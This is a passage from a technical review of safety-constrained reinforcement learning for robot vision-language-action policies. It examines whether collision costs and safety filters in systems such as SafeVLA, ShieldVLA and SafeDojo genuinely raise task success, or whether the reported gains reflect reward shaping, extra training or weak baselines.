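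Huang and colleagues also trained versions of both VLAs on the same number of demonstrations but varied the path. For example, the demonstrator curved left or right or passed above an obstacle. With the same filter, these versions succeeded in 65% to 90% of episodes, so the obstacle itself was not too hard to get past. Some of the varied demonstrations contained no obstacles, so the robot needed experience of different paths more than of obstacles. In another test, $\pi_{0.5}$ learned varied paths only for the sponge task and ordinary ones for the drawer task. With the filter, its success rate on the drawer task still rose from 5% to 65%.

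*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that had milder side effects on a different kind of policy. The policy controls a robot arm that handles a bag and spills its contents without the filter. The filter raised success under two of three starting conditions and left it unchanged under the third. Under one of the two, it occasionally pushed the policy away from its training data, so some attempts did not succeed. Simpler filters also prevented failures, but more often left the robot stalled with the task unfinished.

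### A safety layer that learns the task

In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these losses by replacing the filter's geometry with a second, much smaller policy. The VLA stays frozen and proposes its next eight actions. The small policy receives the resulting path and the positions of the robot's joints and nearby obstacles, then chooses the motion the robot carries out. It can wait for a moving obstacle or take a detour, and it earns reward for staying near the proposed path without having to match it step by step.

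On average across six simulated settings with obstacles, the unfiltered $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded without a collision in 6.1% of episodes, an AEGIS-style filter in 23.7%, and VLA-Stem in 52.8%. These figures exclude successes with collisions, so they don't show how much the native success rate rose.

The tests without obstacles give a cleaner comparison. Success rose from 71.7% to 73.3% at picking up a cube, from 74.5% to 75.2% at stacking cubes, and from 61.4% to 70.6% at stowing household objects. With 3,200 episodes per setting, the 9.2-point gain in stowing is far too large to be chance variation between episodes, and avoiding obstacles can't explain it because there were none. The small policy meant to protect the VLA had trained for about 82 million simulated steps with a reward for completing the task, so it had probably learned to do the task better than the VLA. Freezing the VLA doesn't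 remove the training confound if the safety layer learns from task success.

The AEGIS-style filter, by contrast, didn't learn anything, and its results show that a low collision rate can be misleading. The filtered robot and VLA-Stem both collided in 23% of episodes when picking up a cube among static obstacles. In the other 77%, the filtered robot succeeded about a fifth of the time and VLA-Stem about two thirds. Zou and colleagues inspected the failures and found that small corrections close to the cube often spoiled the grasp. With moving obstacles, the robot avoided collisions in some episodes only because it failed before reaching the difficult part, so its worse performance lowered $c$.

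### Tasks that need contact

Robots often have to touch things to do their job, so a safety rule that doesn't distinguish useful contact from harmful contact can hinder them. To avoid this, KNOWS removes the robot's current target from the list of obstacles. But if the VLA's attention doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, including the object the robot needs to pick up.

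That may explain some of KNOWS's losses on the long tasks. Park and colleagues also tested a simple filter that avoids a single obstacle, whose position it gets from the simulator. With static obstacles, this filter raised success on the long tasks by 2 points at Level I and 1 point at Level II, while KNOWS lowered it by 9.5 and 12 points. Evidently the robot could avoid the obstacle and still finish the task. KNOWS's losses more likely came from errors in locating objects, or from keeping the gripper away from objects that it had to approach.

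Filters that learn what counts as unsafe also have trouble with tasks that require contact. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take their safety rule from a written instruction. Filters that relied on camera images still had high collision rates when the robot had to grab an object or wipe a surface. Filters that had the simulator's exact state kept task success higher, with similar or fewer collisions, so better perception would solve part of the problem.

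A safety constraint would not help if it forbids contact that the task requires. Every success then includes a violation, so the success rate without a violation, $p$, is zero. The formula reduces to $S=cq$, where $c$ is the violation rate and $q$ is the success rate when a violation occurs. Unless $q$ rises, reducing violations lowers the overall success rate proportionally.

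## How a cost can change what the policy learns

Penalizing collisions may raise task success even where the collisions do no harm, because the penalty changes what the robot learns from its attempts. The penalty may give the learning algorithm earlier and clearer information about mistakes, and it may keep the policy from learning behavior that works only in the training houses.

### A signal before the end of the episode

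SafeVLA uses FLaRe's reward, which Zhang and colleagues describe as sparse, meaning the robot is rewarded only when it completes the task. Suppose a robot wedges itself into a corner at step 80 and stays there until step 600. Its reward is 0, the same as for a robot that searched the house sensibly and ran out of time. Since the reward doesn't identify the turn at step 80 as the mistake, the algorithm has to learn this from many other episodes.

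Algorithms of this kind usually train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Once the critic has been trained on enough episodes in which the robot gets stuck, its prediction drops as soon as the robot enters the corner, and the algorithm can attribute the failure to the right action. But the differences in predicted reward are small. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for a success 300 steps away is discounted to about 0.05. An action that raises the chance of that success by 10 percentage points therefore adds about 0.005 to the expected reward, which can easily be too small to detect given the variation between episodes.

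At a weight of 0.1, a collision cost subtracts 0.1 at the step where the bump happens, 20 times the effect of the helpful action above. If robots that collide usually go on to fail, the cost gives the policy an early signal about mistakes that would otherwise affect the reward only much later. Using extra rewards or penalties to guide learning is called reward shaping, and the simplest explanation of a gain like SafeVLA's is that safety costs shape the reward in a useful way.

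This only works if collisions are a good sign of lost progress and the cost comes soon after the mistake. But on Safety-PickUp, most collisions seem to have been harmless. And when a violation unfolds over several steps, Zhang and colleagues put the whole cost on the last step, although the robot may have made its mistake earlier. They suggest that assigning these costs better could let the robot learn from fewer attempts.

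*Seeing Before Colliding*, a study of autonomous racing, makes the stronger objection that the cost and the multiplier both respond too late at racing speeds. The simulator produces a cost only after a collision has begun, and the multiplier grows only after violations have exceeded the budget. The paper proposes adding a cost before any collision, when a vision-language model rates the scene as dangerous. A household robot that moves 20 cm at a time has more room to react, but its cost also comes after the decision that led to the collision.

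### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

Extra rewards can mislead a learner as well as help it. Ng, Harada and Russell studied this problem in 1999. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 seminar slides on their work, illustrates it with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a rider who keeps going back and forth gains a point each time and can score more than one who reaches the goal. A similar problem arose in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for steering away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

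The paper itself, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), identifies a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward when action $a$ takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that the best policies with this extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. The reason is that each potential along the way enters the total twice, with opposite signs:

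$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Whatever the robot does, the extra rewards add up to minus the potential of its starting state, so they shift every policy's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. For the bicycle, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step back would then lose the 3 points gained by the step forward, so going back and forth would no longer add to the score.

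A potential doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy much easier to find. The ideal potential would be the highest expected reward obtainable from each state, because the extra reward would then show immediately whether an action was good. Nobody knows these values in advance, but a rough estimate can replace them. Klassen's example for a robot on a grid is the distance to the goal, adjusted because only about 80% of attempted moves succeed.

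An ordinary collision cost does not have this form. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a test for the case without discounting: the extra rewards along any path that returns to its starting state must add up to zero. When a robot bumps into a chair and backs off to where it was, they add up to a negative number because nothing offsets the collision cost.

A designer could make the cost pass the test by assigning a potential of −1 to every state where the robot touches an obstacle and 0 to all others. Hitting the chair would then subtract 0.99 from the reward. Backing off one step later would add 1, which after discounting exactly cancels the loss. The learner would still get an early warning, but colliding would carry no lasting penalty. A cost meant to make the best policy safer cannot work this way, because it has to change which policy is best.

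Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential-based form is necessary for the guarantee without further assumptions about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. A collision cost may well do no harm to the best policy in a particular home, for instance if the quickest route to every object is already free of obstacles, but this is not guaranteed in general. In the earlier two-route example, a penalty of 0.5 per collision makes the safe route the best one, and the success rate of the best policy drops from 90% to 85%.

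A cost can raise or lower task success. It may help the learner get closer to the best policy, but it may also make that policy worse at the task. Success rises only if the first effect is larger.

### Where the robot gets its practice

A cost also influences which situations the robot practises in. Suppose the robot gets stuck in one training episode in five, from step 100 until the 600-step limit, and the other episodes average 200 steps. Five episodes then take 1,400 steps, and the robot spends 500 of them, more than a third, pushing against furniture. If a penalty teaches it to stay out of corners, it can spend those steps looking for objects instead and get more useful experience from the same amount of training.

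Ending each training episode at the first violation would save those steps more directly. It also penalizes the robot by taking away the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, so the designer doesn't have to choose the size of the penalty. The loss is large for a robot that was about to pick up its target and almost zero for one that was hopelessly stuck.

But a policy trained this way gets no practice at recovering from a collision, even though a test such as Safety-CHORES continues after one. Early termination can also block learning. If most objects lie behind a narrow doorway and an unskilled robot usually brushes the frame, most episodes end at the door and the robot rarely explores the space beyond it. And if the reward includes a penalty for every step, crashing immediately can become the best choice because it avoids later penalties.

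Other methods let the robot continue but switch to a safety objective near danger. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) train one policy to do the task and another to bring the robot back from risky states. Tayal and Nambi similarly have the robot seek reward in safe regions and recover near unsafe ones. In principle this protects task learning, because the safety objective doesn't interfere while the robot is safe.

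*SafeDojo* moves some of the robot's exploration from its environment into a video model, which predicts what the camera would show after a series of actions. Training uses those predictions to estimate future safety costs. The paper argues that constrained methods without such a model need too many attempts and explore unsafely. On SafeLIBERO, SafeDojo had the highest average task success among the methods compared, which included a safety filter and reinforcement learning both with and without a predictive model. But SafeDojo differs from these methods in more than its safety cost. Running it with only the cost switched off would show how much the cost contributed.

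### The same costs as a fixed penalty

FLaRe-RS is a direct test of the simple shaping explanation. It subtracts the safety costs from FLaRe's reward, so it receives the same early warnings as SafeVLA. If those warnings were enough to raise success, FLaRe-RS should have done better than FLaRe. Instead, its success rate was 7.2 percentage points lower than FLaRe's on Safety-ObjNav, 15.5 points lower on Safety-Fetch, and 0.6 points higher on Safety-PickUp.

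One might reply that a fixed penalty and a constraint set the robot different problems. In theory they need not. Suppose constrained training has settled on a multiplier $\lambda^*$. The policy then maximizes

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*\big[J_c(\pi)-b\big]=J_r(\pi)-\lambda^*J_c(\pi)+\lambda^*b.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The best constrained policy is therefore also a best policy under a fixed penalty of $\lambda^*$. Other policies may tie with it under that penalty, and only the budget can break the tie, as with the two routes in the earlier example at a weight of 0.18. The equivalence also holds only approximately for neural networks. But a large difference in success between a multiplier and a fixed penalty of the right size would have to come from how training proceeds.

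FLaRe-RS probably fell well short of the best policy for its own objective. Ignoring discounting, that objective is success rate minus average cost. On Safety-ObjNav, FLaRe-RS scores −4.00 (0.750 − 4.75), while SafeVLA's policy would score −0.99 (0.865 − 1.854). Because SafeVLA succeeded more often and had fewer violations, it would score higher at any weight on cost. Discounting could change this comparison if the two policies differed a lot in when their collisions and successes happened. Otherwise, better training on the same penalty could have given FLaRe-RS both more successes and fewer collisions.

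A penalty of 1 per violation is a poor choice for this kind of training. If a success earns a reward of 1, discounting reduces its value to 0.37 at step 100, so a robot that collides once early on and then finds its target scores lower than one that never moves. One of the robot's 20 actions ends the episode, so while it still collides often, it can improve its score by ending the episode early. This would explain why FLaRe-RS lost the most on Safety-Fetch, where even SafeVLA averages eight or nine violations. The penalty did no damage on Safety-PickUp, where the target is already in view and SafeVLA averages less than half a violation.

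SafeVLA's multiplier, the weight on cost, starts at 0.001. A dozen collisions then subtract only 0.012 in total, so training begins almost as task-only fine-tuning. The weight rises as long as violations exceed the budget. By the time collisions carry a large penalty, the robot may already be good at finding objects, and training can then focus on reducing collisions. That could explain why SafeVLA avoided FLaRe-RS's losses. The low starting weight fits less well with the idea that costs guide the robot towards its goal, because costs have almost no influence at the start of training, when the robot most needs guidance.

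Zhang and colleagues also compared the multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They report that SafeVLA stayed within its cost limit of about 2.32 and succeeded more often than any fixed-weight policy that met the same limit. This suggests that the multiplier is a practical way to reach a chosen level of safety. But each weight is ten times the previous one, so a better weight could lie between two of them, as 0.18 does in the two-route example.

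The comparison is also weak evidence on whether costs improve task learning. A light penalty that left the robot over its budget would be more informative, because it could add guidance without forcing many detours. The highest cost on the researchers' chart is 18.55, which apparently belongs to one of the fixed weights and is 50% above FLaRe's cost of 12.36. A penalty shouldn't make a robot collide more, so the higher cost may reflect large differences between training runs.

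### Regularization

Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A safety constraint could have this effect by ruling out some policies. But reducing the number of candidates does very little by itself. Suppose training picks the best of $N$ policies by their success in $n$ randomly chosen scenes. A standard statistical bound says that, with 95% probability, the chosen policy's success rate on new scenes differs from its rate in those scenes by at most

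$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 scenes and $N=e^{1000}$ policies, the bound is 22.4 percentage points. A constraint that rules out 99.9% of the policies lowers it only to 22.3. Training a real network doesn't select from a finite list of policies, but the calculation shows that which policies a constraint removes matters far more than how many. To help, the constraint would have to remove mainly policies that do well in the training scenes and badly elsewhere. There may be few of these, since Zhang and colleagues describe Safety-CHORES as having millions of unique scenes.

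The constraint also changes the size of the updates. SafeVLA's training combines the two signals as

$$A=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda},$$

where $A_r$ measures how much more reward an action brought than expected, and $A_c$ does the same for cost. When $\lambda$ is 0.001, the reward signal keeps 99.9% of its strength. At $\lambda=1$ it keeps half, and at $\lambda=4$ a fifth. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best, but it can slow down task learning and keep the policy closer to the imitation-trained model it started from. Stopping training early has a similar effect and is a common form of regularization.

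How much this matters depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns these signals into changes to the network's weights. Many optimizers rescale their updates, which would undo much of the shrinkage. A simple test of the idea would be to train FLaRe with smaller updates and no safety constraint. If its success rate also rose, the gain would have nothing to do with safety.

Third, the constraint may stop the policy from exploiting quirks of the simulator. This could help on a physical robot, but it cannot explain SafeVLA's main result. A simulated robot can scrape along walls and ram sofas without damaging its arm, so task-only training may settle on these habits, whereas a constrained policy has to learn to steer properly. SafeVLA's test houses run in the same simulator, so scraping along walls works there too.

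If regularization caused the gain, the constrained policy would do worse than FLaRe in the training houses and better in the test houses. If the costs improved learning, it would do better in both. SafeVLA's 3.85% gain was measured only in test houses, so it fits either explanation. Running both finished policies in a sample of the training houses would help show which is right and would require no further training.

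Results on DivScene, a set of simulated scenes that the policies had not seen in training, give some indirect evidence on whether the constraint prevented overfitting to the training houses. SafeVLA succeeded in 39% of episodes there and FLaRe in 37%, so SafeVLA's advantage was 2 points, down from 4.3 on Safety-ObjNav. It should have grown if the constraint had prevented overfitting. Both policies kept about 45% of their Safety-ObjNav success rates, which gives no sign that the constraint helped SafeVLA cope with new surroundings.

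### Tightening the budget

Zhang and colleagues also trained SafeVLA on Safety-ObjNav with three different cost budgets, each set as a share of FLaRe's cost at the end of training:

| Budget | Success rate | Cumulative cost in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% | 1.16 |
| 20% (SafeVLA's usual setting) | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 86.8% | 5.91 |
| No constraint (FLaRe) | 82.2% | 12.36 |

Among the three constrained runs, success falls as the budget gets tighter, as the smaller-set argument suggests. FLaRe, trained only on the task, does not fit this pattern. It could have learned any of the constrained policies, including the one that succeeded in 86.8% of episodes, but its success rate was 4.6 percentage points lower. If this difference is not due to chance, task-only training failed to find a better policy.

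All of the gain in success came with the looser constraint. Going from no constraint to a 50% budget removed about 6.4 violations per episode, and success rose by 4.6 points. Tightening the budget to 20% removed another 4.1 violations, but success fell by 0.3 points. If every violation had done equal damage to the task, the tighter budget should have added about 2.9 points. Either the remaining collisions were mostly harmless, or the detours needed to avoid them reduced success by as much as avoiding the collisions raised it.

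This pattern doesn't show why a moderate constraint might help, because a better learning signal, regularization and fewer physical collisions could each help most at a moderate strength. The gain may also come from some other difference between the two training procedures that lowered FLaRe's success rate. One more run could test whether the constraint was responsible. With a budget far above FLaRe's cost, the multiplier would fall to zero and SafeVLA's procedure would become task-only fine-tuning. A success rate of only about 82% would then point to the constraint as the source of the gain, while 87% would indicate that FLaRe was a weak baseline. The run would need to be repeated several times to rule out chance.

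### Benchmarks where constrained robots earn less

SafeVLA's result contrasts with older work on constrained learning. In Safety Gym, a set of test environments from 2019, Ray and colleagues found that constrained agents generally earned less reward than unconstrained ones. Learning was imperfect there too, so a safety cost doesn't automatically make up for flaws in training.

The same conflict occurs in more recent methods. *Seeing Before Colliding* compares methods on a task from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Each of the five constrained baselines either earned too little reward or had too high a cost.

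The results differ from SafeVLA's partly because the benchmarks measure different things. In Safety Gym's navigation task, the robot gets a new goal whenever it reaches the last one, until time runs out. Over 600 steps, a robot that needs 50 steps per goal would reach 12 goals, while a more careful one that needs 75 would reach 8, a third fewer. In Safety-CHORES, both would have completed their task, because speed doesn't matter as long as the robot finishes within the limit. Constraints that slow robots down will therefore lower scores in Safety Gym even if they don't affect whether a robot can reach its goal.

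The two benchmarks also differ in how much feedback the task reward provides. Safety Gym's navigation reward includes points for getting closer to the goal, so the robot receives feedback throughout the episode. SafeVLA's robot gets no feedback from its task reward until it succeeds, so safety costs could do more to help it learn. If that is why SafeVLA did better than FLaRe, a potential-based bonus for approaching the target should give FLaRe a similar gain without any safety constraint.

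## Extra training and weak baselines

Fine-tuning under a safety constraint also gives a robot millions of steps of extra practice, so comparing the result with the starting model mixes the effect of the constraint with the effect of practice. The constraint also looks more helpful than it is when the comparison is with a badly trained task-only policy.

### How much of the gain needs no constraint

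The gain over the starting model has two parts:

$$S_{\text{con}}-S_{\text{start}}=(S_{\text{task}}-S_{\text{start}})+(S_{\text{con}}-S_{\text{task}}).$$

The first bracket is what task-only fine-tuning achieves from the same start. Only the second is left for the constraint to explain. The native success rates that Zhang and colleagues report split as follows, with the gains in percentage points:

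| Task | SPOC (start) | FLaRe (task-only) | SafeVLA | Gain without a constraint | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 43.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 39.2 | 4.3 |
| Safety-PickUp | 86.0% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Safety-Fetch | 14.0% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 46.5 | 3.2 |
| Mean | 47.7% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 30.3 | 3.0 |

On average, task-only fine-tuning accounts for 91% of SafeVLA's gain over its starting model, SPOC. The share is lowest on Safety-PickUp, at 76%, because SPOC was already good at picking up objects and extra training improved it less.

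SafeVLA's lead on Safety-ObjNav varies widely with the model it is compared against. SafeVLA is 48.5 points ahead of a version of SPOC with a large SigLIP image encoder, which reached only 38.0% despite learning from more demonstrations. It is 28.1 points ahead of the best imitation-trained model without extra information. The lead is only 6.1 points over PoliFormer, a navigation model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, and 1.6 points over an imitation-trained model that also receives the target's position in the image.

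On Safety-Fetch, giving an imitation-trained SPOC the target's position raised its success from 14.0% to 59.7%, about as high as FLaRe's 60.5%. Much of what SPOC lacked on this task was therefore probably the ability to find and recognize the target, which a robot can learn through practice with a task reward, without a safety rule.

### What the two runs have to share

The constraint accounts for all of the remaining 3 points only if SafeVLA's and FLaRe's training differed in nothing else. Their training clearly matched in some respects. Both policies started from the same SPOC model and learned from the same task reward. FLaRe also trained for at least as many steps. A small difference in steps would matter little anyway, because in SafeVLA's Safety-ObjNav run, success rose quickly during the first million steps and only slowly over the other 14 million.

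It is less certain whether SafeVLA and FLaRe trained in the same scenes. Training in one-room scenes lowered the constrained policy's Safety-ObjNav score by 22 points, so a mismatch with a fifth of that effect could account for SafeVLA's whole lead over FLaRe on this task.

The missing hazards may not have caused that loss, because the other rooms were missing too. Safety-ObjNav makes the robot search a house, and a robot trained in one room never practises going through doorways or deciding which room to try next. Training the same policy in full-sized houses without the hazards would separate the two effects. Training FLaRe in the one-room scenes would show whether a task-only policy loses as much.

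Zhang and colleagues do not state which scenes FLaRe trained in, but there are signs that they were similar to SafeVLA's. FLaRe's cost at the end of training was 11.60, close to its 12.36 in the test houses, as one would expect if the training houses were about as hazardous. It also succeeded 17.7 points more often than the constrained policy trained in the one-room scenes. And many of the hazards, such as narrow corners and crowded shelves, are common in large computer-generated houses even when no one adds them on purpose. A large difference between the training scenes therefore seems unlikely, but a small one could still account for part of the gain.

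### Tuning, checkpoints and extra information

Two runs with the same settings may not be equally well tuned, because a learning rate that suits one objective can be too high or too low for another. Zhang and colleagues list the same learning rate, number of parallel simulations and other optimizer settings for SafeVLA and FLaRe-RS, but list none of these for plain FLaRe.

They also tried more variations of the constrained method, including different budgets, fixed weights and two other ways of enforcing the constraint. The PID variant adjusts the multiplier according to the size, history and trend of the violation. The augmented variant adds a further penalty for exceeding the budget.

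| Method | Safety-ObjNav | Safety-PickUp | Safety-Fetch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, standard multiplier | 86.5% | 92.8% | 63.7% | 81.0% |
| SafeVLA, augmented | 84.9% | 92.8% | 67.3% | 81.7% |
| SafeVLA, PID | 85.9% | 86.2% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 91.2% | 60.5% | 78.0% |

With the PID variant, the average gain over FLaRe shrinks to 0.6 points, and success on Safety-PickUp is 5 points lower than FLaRe's. With the augmented variant, the average gain is 3.7 points. Average success therefore differs by about 3 points between two reasonable ways of applying the same constraint, which is as much as the gain SafeVLA is known for.

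In SafeVLA's favour, all three variants beat FLaRe on Safety-ObjNav and Safety-Fetch. But each variant is compared with the same FLaRe result, so the three wins aren't independent, and all three variants would look good if that run was poorly tuned. The augmented variant's 67.3% on Safety-Fetch also shows that the network can do at least 6.8 points better than FLaRe did, so task-only training had not reached its limit.

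Developers also have to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network from training, to test. Suppose a policy has levelled off at a true success rate of 82%, and they test five checkpoints on 200 scenes each. Each result has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the best of five independent results will on average be 3.2 points too high. Using the same 200 scenes for every checkpoint makes this error smaller, because the mix of easy and hard cases no longer varies. The comparison is biased towards the first method if developers choose the best checkpoint for one method and the last one for the other. Zhang and colleagues describe a split into training and test houses but no third set for choosing checkpoints, so it isn't clear how they chose theirs.

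Finally, SafeVLA's costs contain information that FLaRe never received. To decide whether a collision counts as a corner violation, the simulator uses a map of the house to count the reachable and unreachable points around the robot. The rule for fragile collections uses the positions of all movable objects to find clusters. Neither robot has this information during testing, but SafeVLA's training used it to mark particular moves as mistakes. SafeVLA therefore got more feedback than FLaRe from a similar amount of practice.

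The comparison is fair for a developer deciding whether to add safety costs, because the extra feedback comes with those costs. FLaRe with a bonus for approaching the target would be a better comparison for testing whether safety itself raises success.

### ShieldVLA and the missing task-only run

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA has a success rate 13 percentage points higher and a cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's method. Their paper also includes an unconstrained policy, but it appears to have had no reinforcement learning.

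ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in how it uses safety information. A second network, the safety critic, estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Let $\ell(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. The critic approximates

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

which is the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot does everything it can to stay safe. A robot that is driving towards a table but can still brake has a positive value. Once it is too fast to stop, the value is negative, even though it hasn't touched anything yet. SafeVLA's cumulative cost, by contrast, adds up violations after they happen.

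During training, if the critic rates the robot's action above a threshold, the policy learns from the task reward alone. Otherwise, the policy ignores the reward and learns to choose a safer action. A vision-language model provides the safety margins by scoring camera images for hazards such as a close obstacle or a lack of room to turn.

In an ablation that isolates the gate's effect, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and the image scores but replaced the gate with an adjustable penalty, as in Lagrangian training. On TurtleBot-Nav, where a small wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball, success fell from 54% to 33%. Only safe runs count as successes, so the result doesn't show how often the robot reached the ball overall.

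The main results give a success rate and an average cumulative cost for each method:

| Environment | Unconstrained | SafeVLA's method | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simulated car) | 8%, cost 45.7 | 22%, cost 2.66 | 32%, cost 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 30%, cost 22.2 | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 45%, cost 13.2 | 59%, cost 1.82 | 68%, cost 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 15%, cost 14.1 | 34%, cost 8.98 | 49%, cost 5.50 |
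| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 10%, cost 45.0 | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.50 |

The five differences in success between ShieldVLA and SafeVLA's method do average 13 points. The 57% reduction in cost is harder to explain, since the five reductions average 47% and comparing total costs gives 55%.

Tayal and Nambi write that the unconstrained policy came from standard fine-tuning without a safety mechanism, and that all methods had the same number of interactions with the environment. But the unconstrained policy's results look like those of a policy trained only by imitation. On Safety-CHORES Fetch, its cost is 14.1, almost the same as the 13.97 that Zhang and colleagues measured for SPOC and far from FLaRe's 43.36. Its success rates on the two Safety-CHORES tasks, 45% and 15%, are also close to SPOC's 43% and 14%, even though SPOC's figures include successes with violations. On TurtleBot-Nav,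 it succeeded in 30% of episodes, and an appendix gives about 30% for a policy trained only by imitation.

If the unconstrained policy is the starting model, ShieldVLA's average lead of 28 points over it includes the full effect of reinforcement learning. For SafeVLA, reinforcement learning accounted for about nine tenths of the total gain. A task-only policy with the same training might have closed much of the gap, although ShieldVLA's success rate also depends on avoiding violations.

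The paper is more useful as a check on SafeVLA's safety results. Tayal and Nambi's version of SafeVLA had a cost of 1.82 on the navigation task, close to Zhang and colleagues' 1.85, and 8.98 on Safety-Fetch, close to the higher of Zhang and colleagues' two figures. But they didn't include FLaRe in the comparison, so they could not test whether SafeVLA completes more tasks than a task-only policy.

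### A task-only run that hardly improved

*SafeDojo* includes the comparison that ShieldVLA lacks. It applies SafeVLA's method and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that here receives only a task reward, to the same starting model. That model is a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA for robot arms, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations of the SafeLIBERO tasks. Training used only the Level I scenes. The native success rates were as follows, with the last column in percentage points:

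| Scenes | Start | PPO (task-only) | SafeVLA's method | SafeVLA's method minus PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I, Spatial | 29.5% | 35.0% | 41.0% | +6.0 |
| Level I, Goal | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | −0.5 |
| Level I, Object | 50.5% | 48.5% | 54.5% | +6.0 |
| Level I, Long | 45.0% | 49.0% | 38.0% | −11.0 |
| Level I, mean | 52.1% | 54.1% | 54.3% | +0.1 |
| Level II, Spatial | 57.0% | 57.5% | 68.5% | +11.0 |
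| Level II, Goal | 62.0% | 64.5% | 67.5% | +3.0 |
| Level II, Object | 63.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% | +5.0 |
| Level II, Long | 26.5% | 24.5% | 23.0% | −1.5 |
| Level II, mean | 52.1% | 52.1% | 56.5% | +4.4 |

The constraint made no difference on average in the training scenes, because gains in two suites cancelled a large loss on the long tasks. The constrained policy was 4.4 points ahead at Level II, where the obstacles were in new places.

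That lead is less impressive than it looks because PPO was a weak baseline. PPO improved on its starting model by only 2 points at Level I and not at all at Level II, so beating PPO at Level II meant little more than beating the starting model. FLaRe, by contrast, had gained 30 points on SafeVLA's tasks. PPO's starting model also had room to improve, since another task-only method reached 60.6% at Level I from the same starting model.

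The result fits the idea that safety costs improve the learning signal. PPO made almost no progress with the task reward alone, while training that also used costs did make progress, at least at Level II. But a better-tuned PPO might have made the same progress without the costs.

The time limits also seem to have differed between methods. AEGIS, the runtime safety filter by Hu and colleagues, never succeeded on two of the Level I long tasks and averaged exactly 500 steps on both, which points to a limit of 500. SafeVLA's method averaged 583.6 steps on one of the same tasks, so its limit must have been higher. A short limit therefore can't explain why SafeVLA's method did badly on the long tasks, but AEGIS may have lost some successes because it had less time.

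AEGIS also shows how much a baseline's score depends on who runs it and with which VLA. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS raised average success on SafeLIBERO by 9.7 points, but adding it to OpenVLA-OFT in *SafeDojo*'s Level I tests lowered success from 52.1% to 32.4%. The different VLA may explain the discrepancy, but a reader who saw only the second result would think that any method keeping success above 50% had overcome a serious weakness of safety filters.

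*SafeDojo* also tested the policies on physical robot arms, with ten trials of each of five tasks. The starting model succeeded in 10 of its 50 trials, PPO in 18 and SafeVLA's method in 20. Task-only training with PPO therefore added eight successes, and SafeVLA's constrained training added ten. This is a rare physical comparison between the two kinds of training, and the results follow the same pattern as in SafeVLA's simulated homes.

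### Separating the world model from the safety cost

SafeDojo's own method trains the policy in a predictive video model, or world model, instead of the simulator. At Level I it reached 64.5%, 12.4 points above the starting model. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a world model with a task reward and no safety cost, reached 60.6% from the same start, so about 8.5 of the 12.4 points were possible without a safety cost. At Level II, WMPO gained 3.6 points and SafeDojo 4.9.

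The remaining 3.9 and 1.3 points aren't due only to the safety cost, because WMPO differs from SafeDojo in other ways. The size of the gain also depends heavily on which system SafeDojo is compared with. WoVR, another world-model method without a safety cost, succeeded in 50.6% of Level I episodes, slightly less than the starting model. SafeDojo's gain over WoVR would be 13.9 points. On the physical robots, WoVR did better than WMPO, succeeding 66% of the time compared with 52%, while SafeDojo reached 76%.

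*SafeDojo* includes a more direct test, which changes parts of the method on one Level I task, moving a bowl that stands between a small dish and a plate. The full method succeeded in 60% of episodes and an unconstrained version in 40%. *SafeDojo* attributes the difference to risky shortcuts, in which the arm gets blocked, loses its grip or pushes the target away. But the unconstrained version also replaced GRPO, the algorithm SafeDojo uses to update the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. WMPO, which also has no safety cost, succeeded in 56% of episodes on this task, only 4 points below the full method.

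The same task shows how much tuning can contribute. SafeDojo's multiplier needs a starting value, and the paper gives the following success rates:

| Initial weight on cost | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 36% |

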